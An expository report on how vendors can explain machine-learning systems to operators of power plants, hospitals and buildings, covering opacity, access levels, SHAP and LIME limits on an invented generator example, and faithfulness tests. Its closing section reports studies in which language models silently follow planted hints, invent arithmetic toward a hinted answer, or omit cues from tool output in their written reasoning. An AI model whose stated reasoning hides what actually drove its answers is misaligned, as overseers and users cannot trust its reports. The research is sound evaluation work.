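# Explaining Vendor-Supplied AI to the Operators of Safety-Critical Systems

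## Who operates, who supplies, and what is hidden

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, wreck equipment or cut off an essential service. Examples include power stations, intensive-care wards, aircraft and water networks. Software has helped run these systems for decades, but more of it now uses machine learning, which fits a model to large amounts of data instead of relying on rules written by an engineer. Often a different company builds the model, keeps it on its own servers and can change it remotely. Operators still have to decide whether to act on the model's output. When they cannot inspect the model or all the data that goes into it, how much anyone can explain to them depends partly on the technology and partly on what the supplier reveals.

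Much of this AI forecasts breakdowns. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) cites case studies from Maersk, DNV GL and Wärtsilä of AI that predicts equipment failures and plans routes. Hospitals buy software that marks suspicious areas on scans and scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) describes learned controllers for heating, ventilation and lighting, including one tried in a university building.

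*AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, by the research institute RAND Europe, lists maintenance, demand forecasting and support for operating decisions among the uses of AI in energy and water. It also reports limited visibility of where such AI is running and how far organisations have come to depend on it.

### A warning about a generator

GE Vernova, a maker of turbines and generators, sells failure prediction as a service. According to its *Proactive support*, a gateway at the power station collects measurements from the main machines and sends them to the company's server. Software there analyses them using digital twins, models of how each machine should behave. GE Vernova's engineers then send warnings and advice to the plant.

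*Inside Success Story* (Vinyard, 2026) describes a case at a European plant with a similar service. The vendor's early-warning software, SmartSignal, raised an alert when vibration at a generator bearing crept past its limit. The alert went to an engineer at GE Vernova, who notified a group of specialists at the power company and recommended a closer vibration analysis. Site staff watched the bearing and inspected the generator at the next planned outage. Several distance pieces (spacers in the winding at the end of the rotor) had come loose. After the repair, the vibration fell back to the level the model predicted.

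Vinyard directs product marketing at GE Vernova, and a success story leaves out the alerts that came to nothing, but two details of the case still matter. The warning went through two other groups of people before it reached the site. Also, "vibration too high at this bearing" correctly explained why the software raised the alarm, but it did not identify the fault. The loose parts were in the rotor winding, and it took an inspection to find them.

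The control-room engineer at such a plant is the operator, the person who works with the system in real time, as a pilot or a nurse does elsewhere. The power company is the deployer, which uses the system and employs the operators. GE Vernova is the vendor. (The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.) A regulator sets the conditions under which the plant may run, and when something goes wrong, an investigator tries to find out why.

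These parties know different things. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant that a financial firm bought from a vendor starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its logs and the assistant's instructions, but only the vendor can test whether somebody tampered with the training data. An outside regulator has little beyond the harmful outputs, so it reaches the weakest conclusions.

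The people responsible for a system are not always the ones who know how it works. Zech and colleagues point out that building managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, and must be able to explain a failure to tenants or regulators, although somebody else may have built the controller. A welfare scandal in the Netherlands illustrates what can happen when those responsible cannot explain a system. According to *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), families wrongly flagged by a learning algorithm were told that officials had no access to its inputs, and some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

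The vendor, too, lacks some information. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's staff have the deepest technical access, but outsiders often come across behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests. An engineer beside the generator can hear it and feel the casing, information that a server in another country doesn't get unless sensors record it.

### Three causes of ignorance

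The usual starting point is a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which distinguishes three reasons an algorithm may be opaque to the people it affects. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, pairs each with a remedy. First, companies and governments may conceal how the algorithm works, to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. New laws or appointed auditors could address this. Second, people may lack the training to read code, which calls for education or for journalists who can explain the code. Third, the model may draw on so many variables and examples that no one, however skilled, can follow its logic. In that case, only a different design would help.

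Later papers classify opacity differently. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) uses only two kinds, avoidable and intrinsic. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes six, for AI governance in general, but keeps Burrell's main point that different forms of opacity need different remedies.

Burrell was writing about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores. People mostly know what goes into these systems, because their own activity produces it, and they find out what comes out, but what happens in between is obscure. In a power station or a large building, much of what determines the outcome may also never reach a screen. For vendor-supplied AI, a slightly altered version of Burrell's division works better, with model opacity, vendor opacity and partial observability as the three causes. Technical illiteracy is no longer a separate cause,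 because it is a fact about the reader and belongs with the question of what counts as an explanation.

Model opacity is the difficulty of understanding a model's behaviour even with access to its internals. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* gives the example of a deep-learning model that helps radiologists find abnormalities on chest X-rays, and whose logic its own developers cannot interpret. Nobody is withholding information, and giving the hospital a complete copy of the model would not help the radiologist understand it.

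Vendor opacity is ignorance that results from a vendor withholding information or access it could give. For example, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), industrial control guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), warns that a vendor's silence can prevent insight into functions that open outside connections or modify standard engineering workflows. A vendor could say in one sentence whether its product connects to the internet.

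Partial observability means seeing only some of the inputs, states and changes that determine what a system does. Zech and colleagues worked in a university building that had sensors in only some places, and they report that in buildings generally, many sensors fail without any signal. The effect of a new temperature setting depends on sunlight, air flow and the heat stored in the walls, and instruments don't record much of this. The operator would still lack this information if the controller were simple and its code were published.

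One product may soon combine all three. GE Vernova's *Intelligence at Work* describes a planned layer of generative AI that will turn a SmartSignal alert into a ranked list of recommendations. The layer will draw on manuals, specifications, experts' knowledge and past cases, including the vendor's own case library. Suppose the operator sees a recommendation to inspect the bearing. Even the makers of generative models find them hard to interpret. The operator may also be unable to look up the past cases behind the recommendation unless the vendor opens its library. If the trouble is a loose spacer inside the rotor, neither the operator nor the vendor has a sensor on the spacer.

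Whether disclosure can fix each of these gaps depends on who holds the missing fact. If the vendor holds it, the remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to the operator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details of the most advanced systems are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so independent auditors should examine them. If nobody recorded the fact, the vendor cannot disclose it, and the plant needs another sensor or a better log.

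How much model opacity limits useful disclosure is contested. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people exaggerate the problem. A vendor that cannot explain how its model turns inputs into outputs can still say what it designed the model to do and what data it used. They add that whoever chooses the algorithm also chooses how opaque it will be, and that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse. They are writing about decisions such as loans and hiring, so a buyer would have to test how much performance is lost on a given turbine or ward. Their argument still applies to a power company, which can learn a good deal from such disclosure about when to trust a model, even if the model remains inscrutable.

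### Four levels of access

What a party can find out depends on what it can access. The table lists four levels of access, using the power company in the generator case as the example. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input.

| Access | What it consists of | What it would give the power company |
|---|---|---|
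| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | The readings it sent and the alerts it got back |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, configuration and version records, without weights or training data | A dated record of readings processed and alerts raised, the alarm limits in force, and the model version |
| White-box | The model's internals, such as weights and activations | The means to take the model apart, if it can find specialists to do so |
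| Outside-the-box | Records about the system, such as a description of its training data, test results and known faults | Which kinds of generator the vendor trained the model on, and how often it missed a fault or gave a false alarm |

"Grey-box" has more than one meaning in the literature. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations or the probabilities from which it picks its next word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the logs, prompts and settings that surround the model, with no view of its internals. This report uses their meaning from here on because it matches what a deployer can realistically hold. They call this the most common position in practice, but add that real access is patchy. For example, a firm may have its logs but lack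 the prompts.

Outside-the-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box. A company can have extensive test results for a model it cannot query, or be able to query a model without having its test results.

Many operators do not have even black-box access, which Casper and colleagues take to include the freedom to design inputs and test them. A control-room engineer who waits for the software's warnings cannot enter a made-up vibration reading to see what happens, and may not know which readings the software used.

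### Five questions

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as something that makes a subject understandable to a particular group for a particular goal. Information that explains a system to one person can therefore be useless to another. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which deals with nuclear sites among others, concludes that designers must first establish who is asking for an explanation and what the system will be doing, and should involve operators in the design.

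A clear explanation can still be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Casper and colleagues quote a nearly equivalent requirement from NIST, the US standards institute, that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". Unfaithful explanations are a greater concern when the vendor writes them. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders receive the documents, from communication, in which whoever holds the secret describes the contents and outsiders cannot check the description. Even a faithful explanation may not identify the fault, as happened with the generator alert.

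An operator or deployer may need to know what the AI is doing now, why it produced a particular output, whether they can rely on it in a particular case, what has changed, and what happened in an incident.

Where the AI acts directly on the machinery, operators have only seconds to understand what it is doing. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them. A plain status display helps without requiring operators to understand how the model works. It shows whether the system is on, which inputs are live, and what the system is about to do.

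Most research on explainable AI addresses the question "Why this output?", usually with a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact by a separate method or by the model itself. A common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) observes that data scientists can interpret such scores but factory-floor operators can rarely act on them. In its example, a system for monitoring tired workers, the method identified the angular velocity of a chest-worn motion sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors of fatigue. That may well be right, but it doesn't tell a supervisor what to do. People at work tend to ask contrastive questions, such as why the system cannot do one thing instead of another. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether present explainability tools are adequate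 for industrial control. The time available also varies widely. A pilot may have seconds, while the fictional generator tool in the CISA and ACSC guidance is meant to give 30 days' warning.

A wrong output can come with an intelligible reason, so an operator deciding whether to rely on an output also needs the record of errors on similar machines or patients. Somebody has to compile that record beforehand. Error rates are harder to interpret when faults are rare. Suppose a fault develops in one machine-month out of 1,000, and the software catches every fault but also gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy months. In 1,000 machine-months it will raise about eleven alarms, of which one is real. An operator who knows this will check a second instrument before shutting anything down. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company can disclose error rates of this sort without endangering its trade secrets.

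That record holds only for the system the vendor tested, so deployers need to know what has changed since. A notice before each update and a dated list of versions would meet this need. Both should be timely, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Some changes start with the deployer. If a plant alters its production process, a model that hasn't been updated can become less accurate, and the vendor may not know.

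After an incident, investigators have weeks or months to work, but the standard of proof is higher because their findings may have to stand up in court or before a regulator. They need to reconstruct one past event, and a general account of the model is not enough for that. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that some of the most direct evidence, such as the exact text in a language model's context when it answered, exists only briefly and that systems rarely store it. If the vendor has since updated the model without notice, rerunning the same inputs may give a different result. The deployer therefore has to arrange for logging before an incident occurs.

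## Theory: what an outsider can learn about a model

The two best-known methods of feature attribution, LIME and SHAP, need no access to a model's internals. A user changes the inputs and works out from the changes in the output how much each input mattered. That suits vendor-supplied AI, but the methods assign no importance to an input that the user cannot change or does not know about.

Consider an invented tool that gives a generator a fault score of

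0.1 + 0.3T + 0.2V + 0.4H

and sounds an alarm once the score reaches 0.6. T is 1 when the bearing temperature is high and 0 when it is normal. V works the same way for vibration. The operator can see both. H comes from a data feed that the vendor keeps to itself, perhaps a flag that goes to 1 when generators of the same type have failed elsewhere. This morning the temperature is high, the vibration is normal and the flag is on. The score is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8, the alarm sounds, and the operator wants to know why.

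Suppose an engineer at the power company can send the tool any values of T and V and read the score that comes back. This is more access than many operators have.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simpler one, called a local surrogate. The software makes many altered copies of the case, usually by blanking out some of its inputs, and runs each copy through the original model. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original case. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a handful of inputs, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. On a laptop of the time, explaining one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 copies. Explaining one output of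 an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear formula will match it. They proposed measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result.

The generator has only four combinations of temperature and vibration readings to try. With the flag on throughout, the scores are 0.5 when both readings are normal, 0.8 with high temperature alone, 0.7 with high vibration alone, and 1.0 with both. The formula 0.5 + 0.3T + 0.2V passes through all four points, however they are weighted. LIME therefore attributes 0.3 to temperature and nothing to vibration, which is normal today. Because the fit is perfect, the safeguard that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed does not reveal that an input is missing.

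### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. The credit for input i, written φᵢ, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and |F| is how many there are. S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and the sum Σ runs over every such group, including the empty one. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values and the others count as absent. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before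 i when the inputs join one at a time in random order. The formula gives the average change in output when i joins, taken over every order of joining.

Most models cannot run with an input missing. As *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes, the software fills each gap with values drawn from a background dataset. Let the background here be a healthy machine, with T and V both 0. With two inputs, each bracketed fraction is ½. The output is 0.5 with nothing present and 0.8 with temperature present. Adding vibration changes neither figure, because today's vibration is the same as the background's. So

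φ for temperature = ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3

φ for vibration = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0

The starting value of 0.5, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value, plus the two credits gives 0.8. They proved that Shapley values are the only credits of this additive kind that satisfy three conditions. The base value and the credits must add up to the actual output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall when a change to the model makes that input matter more. The proof takes the list of inputs as given.

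The number of groups doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so the software usually tries only a sample of groups and estimates the credits with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

### The input that never appears

Both methods attribute the alarm to temperature alone. Temperature did matter, because if it had been normal, the score would have been 0.5 and the alarm would not have sounded. But the alarm also would not have sounded if the vendor's flag had been off, since the score would have been 0.4. An engineer who checks the bearing's cooling is therefore acting on a true but incomplete reason.

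More queries of the same sort would not help. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs at the inputs the method reaches. Every query here had H at 1, so the tool's behaviour with H at 0 did not affect the result. A second model with no hidden input, 0.5 + 0.3T + 0.2V, would have given identical answers.

| Temperature | Vibration | Tool, flag on | Second model | Tool, flag off |
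|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| High | Normal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Normal | High | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| High | High | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

While the flag is on, the two can't be told apart by their answers. Once the flag is off, the real tool would score this morning's readings 0.4 and stay silent, while the other would score them 0.8 and sound the alarm. An operator who had learned that high temperature alone sets off the alarm could take the real tool's silence to mean that the bearing had cooled.

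Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives it a general form. Suppose o is everything an observer can record, with probability distribution p(o), and z is whatever is hidden. Any theory about the hidden part amounts to a rule q(z | o), the probability of each hidden value given the records. The combined account is p(o) × q(z | o). Summing this over all the hidden values gives p(o) again for any choice of q, so all such theories fit the records equally well. The paper is about hiring, healthcare and legal services, but the algebra applies to any hidden quantity. Without further assumptions, only a new kind of evidence can decide between the theories. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about experiments on a model: adding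 a kind of query can shrink the set of explanations that fit, but never enlarge it. For the generator, a single query with the flag off would be enough to decide between the explanations.

Deployers are more likely to have logs than permission to run experiments, and logs can mislead in another way. Suppose vibration stays normal throughout the log and temperature is high in half the entries. The flag is on in 80% of the high-temperature entries and in 20% of the others. The average score is then 0.72 when temperature is high and 0.18 when it is normal. An analyst comparing the two averages would estimate temperature's weight at 0.54, when it is actually 0.3. By the textbook formula that Mukundan and colleagues set out, the error equals the weight of the omitted input, here the flag, times its covariance with temperature, divided by the variance of temperature, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

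### What one documented number would add

Now suppose the vendor's manual gives the base score, meaning the score when every input is at zero, as 0.1. Temperature adds 0.3 and vibration adds nothing, so the operator expects 0.4, but the screen shows 0.8. Something not on the operator's list accounts for the other 0.4. The stated base score also rules out the second model, whose base is 0.5. The operator cannot tell from this which input is missing, or whether the vendor has instead changed the model since writing the manual. But the operator now has a specific question for the vendor, without the vendor having disclosed its data feed or its model.

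This only works if the manual defines the base score carefully. SHAP's base value is the average output over the background data, and for a linear model an input's credit is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its average. (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that for the version of SHAP that fills gaps with values typical of the known readings, this holds only if the inputs are independent.) Suppose the vendor runs SHAP, with H properly included, on a background of healthy machines for which the flag was on 90% of the time. The base value is then 0.46. Temperature gets 0.3, vibration 0, and the flag 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. These add up to the full score of 0.8, but the flag looks trivial even though switching it off would halve the score. This happens even though the vendor has hidden nothing and used SHAP correctly, because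 SHAP measures departures from the background and so gives almost no credit to an input for being on if it is nearly always on. The manual can avoid this problem by defining the base score as the score with every input at a stated reference value.

### Limits that remain when every input is known

The generator tool is about as simple as a model can be, because the effects of its inputs just add up. With a more complicated model, attribution can fail even if the user has the full list of inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known results of this kind, which apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the current output and the average output over the background. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs,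 each input's credit depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common with neural networks, have both properties. The theorems don't cover LIME.

The first assumption is that the input varies continuously around its present value and that the background data include some values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

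Under these assumptions, suppose a user tries to tell from the credits alone which of two behaviours a model has near the current case, such as whether the score rises or falls with temperature. Specificity and sensitivity are the user's worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model. The main theorem is that specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, so the user can do no better than someone who ignores the explanation and guesses at random.

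To see why, suppose a model uses only temperature. Its score is 0.6 at today's 80 degrees, and its average score over past readings is 0.2. Completeness requires the credit for temperature to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The score could be either rising or falling as the temperature passes 80 degrees, since either curve can average 0.2 if it bends suitably at other temperatures. An operator who reads the credit as "cool the bearing and the score will drop" would be right if the score is rising at 80 degrees and wrong if it is falling.

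These are worst cases, and the models vendors train may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They proved that, in one very simple family of curves, the credit has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every task, while LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables of numbers. On images, no method clearly beat chance. The tasks tested only small changes to an input, and other ways of measuring faithfulness can give different results.

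*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about how much an explanation tells its reader. Its test starts with all the models that could have produced the output the user saw, then removes those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has less capacity to fit random labels than the original set. SHAP fails this test for decision trees, models built from chains of yes-or-no splits, if the trees can be of any depth. The SHAP credits for a case depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one input value with that case. A deep enough tree can give almost any outputs at the other points.

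Günther and his co-authors conclude that current explanations of single outputs are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That seems too strong for a control room, because their test concerns knowledge of the whole model and an operator deciding about one alarm needs less. A plant engineer can also use some knowledge of physics to rule out many of the trees that the theorem allows. But a safety case has to cover alarms that have not happened yet, which requires knowledge of the wider model, so the result applies fully there.

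Inputs that move together, which are common in machinery, cause a further difficulty. A failing bearing, for example, tends to get hotter and shake more, so two models can predict faults equally well even if one relies mainly on temperature and the other on vibration. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the vendor retrains it, and complete. (Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs; Bilodeau's theorems use the word differently.) A ranking that always puts the same input first must be wrong about one of the two models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

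For an operator, this means the leading reason given for an alarm can switch from temperature to vibration after routine retraining, with no change in the machine. One remedy is to report the two together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proved a related impossibility for very simple functions of correlated inputs, recommends giving credit to groups of inputs. Caraker and colleagues average the credits over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie where the data cannot separate two inputs. Only the vendor can retrain its model that many times, but an operator can use the answer "temperature and vibration together."

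### When the stated reason may be untrue

All of this assumes that the vendor calculates its explanations honestly. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that the user of a remote service cannot tell from one decision and one explanation that the service's stated reasons are untrue.

Detecting an undisclosed input requires at least two cases that match on every input the service admits to using but receive different decisions. In the worst case, a user might have to test every possible combination of input values to find such a pair. For a neural network trained on a German credit dataset with 24 inputs, Le Merrer and Trédan estimated that a user would need to test between 160 and 2,555 pairs, depending on which inputs were involved, to be 99% confident of catching the use of an undisclosed input. A service could prevent this testing by limiting the number of queries.

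Pooling many users' explanations is of limited help in checking them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with a region around the case where the rule should hold. To check the rule, an auditor needs other cases inside the region, and the number of cases required is inversely proportional to the region's share of the data. In one constructed example, a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, that limit is about one case in 20,000. The analysis does not cover SHAP, because SHAP's credits do not come with a region. For tables with few columns, the regions can be large enough to check.

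*XAudit* (2022) reports more hopeful results. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, though the worst cases still took many. But it left incorrect explanations, which are the concern here, for later work.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. More access would expose an undisclosed input, but it would not guarantee a single account of how the model works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network trained to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers could see every internal value, and they found perfect implementations of two candidate algorithms in the same network.

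### What the theorems leave open

Simple models can still be explained despite these results. If the vendor states that its tool is linear and lists T, V and H as the inputs, an engineer who can set all three can recover the model completely with four queries, one with every input at zero and one with each input switched on alone. For more complicated models, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose a limit on the model's depth or on how sharply its output can change. Alternatively, the developer could certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

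A list of inputs is useful even without the weights. The vendor could disclose that the score uses a flag for failures at other customers, and whether the flag is currently on, without naming those customers. The engineer would then know that tests run with the flag on cannot show how the tool behaves when it is off.

Querying a model many times can also work where a summary of it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a user can find out whether a model responds to nearby changes in its inputs by trying enough of them, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. With ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect such a response over 90% of the time and raise no false alarms. With one input, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five evaluations. The number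 of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this testing belongs on a test copy of the model and not on the system guarding the generator.

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) derives a minimum number of queries for methods such as LIME and SHAP by treating each query as a message over a noisy line. Finding which 3 of 20 inputs matter means choosing among 1,140 possibilities, which takes about 10 bits of information. If each query supplied a tenth of a bit (an illustrative figure), the user would need at least about 100 queries, and no software could reliably find the answer with fewer. The paper also reports that the standard regressions sometimes failed even when there were enough queries for a reliable answer in principle. A vendor that displays SHAP values should therefore be able to say how many queries were used to compute them.

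The deployer can also check the logs, which takes less effort than experimenting and needs no permission. If the same high temperature and normal vibration readings scored 0.8 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, something other than those two readings affected the score. Le Merrer and Trédan's user has to search for such a pair, but here the plant's normal operation produces it. The pair is not evidence of bad faith, because a hidden input, a model update or randomness in the software could each cause it. To help tell these causes apart, the log should record the model version next to each score. If the vendor sends SHAP credits with its alerts, the deployer can also check whether they add up to the score each time. This catches arithmetic errors and missing inputs, but not a hidden input that the vendor has included in the base value.

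Sometimes an operator has to act without knowing the hidden value. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified for every value the hidden input might take. When only temperature is high, the generator's score is 0.8 or 0.4 depending on the hidden flag, so the flag determines whether the alarm sounds. When vibration is also high, the score is 1.0 or 0.6, and the alarm sounds either way. An operator could treat this second alarm as based on the plant's own readings, but only if the vendor has disclosed that the flag adds no more than 0.4.

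## Tests on models: whether a stated reason is the real one

An explanation of an output is a claim about what caused it, so the direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. In the invented generator tool, switching off the vendor's hidden flag would have stopped the alarm, so an explanation that named only the high temperature left out a cause. The same test can show that a stated reason had no effect. An explanation that cited the machine's age would be wrong if the score stayed the same whatever age a tester entered.

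Anyone running such a test has to control the input being tested. A power company can't control a vendor's private data feed, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who could query a model freely or inspect its internals.

### Saliency maps

The best-known early tests concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps on models they had deliberately damaged. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the map after each layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should degrade as that learning is lost. In the other test they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise its training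 images but does no better than chance on new ones, so a sensible-looking map of a new image cannot be explaining the network's output.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same picture however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed, because the signs of its scores changed almost at once but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. A crisp outline around a shadow on an X-ray is therefore not evidence that the network used the shadow.

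Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggested that randomising the weights adds noise to the maps, so a map can change for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing as the bare minimum for an explanation method. The weight test also requires access to the weights, so a hospital cannot run it on a product hosted elsewhere, although it can ask the vendor for the result. Passing is not evidence of good faith either, since whoever controls a model can make a post-hoc explainer report harmless reasons.

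### Planting a hint

Explanations from a large language model usually come as text. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and these read like a person's working. To test whether the steps give the real reason for an answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours A, or an answer left in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the steps mention it.

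In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of the relevant cases for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek. It also describes a trigonometry problem to which the testers had added "the answer is 4". The model's derivation arrived at 4 and included some invented arithmetic. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily more complete.

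Faithfulness rates vary a good deal between studies. Using their own set of cues, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, with Anthropic's six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A buyer should therefore distrust any single faithfulness figure on a vendor's data sheet if the vendor doesn't describe the test that produced it.

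Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", with ten answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres for one version, but for the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

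Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These figures are not comparable with the hint rates because they count every pair, including the great majority that showed no bias, while the hint studies count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Rewording a question may also change which facts a model retrieves, which could explain some of the contradictions. However, the researchers could partly predict the bias from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning, which counts against this explanation.

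This test needs only black-box access, so a deployer can run it. A plant could ask its assistant whether pump A is more likely to fail than pump B and, in a separate session, whether B is more likely to fail than A. If the assistant repeatedly answered yes to both, something other than the pumps' condition would be influencing its answers.

In a vendor's product, much of what influences the model will come from retrieved documents and data, not from the operator's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 models a cue about the user's preferences, for example on a vote about resettling refugees, and put the same words either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. They then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference had reasoning that stated the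 decision to follow it.

On every model that share was lower when the cue came through the tool. The gap ran from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share also fell when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. What matters to an overseer is the share of all answers that follow a cue silently, which is

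share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

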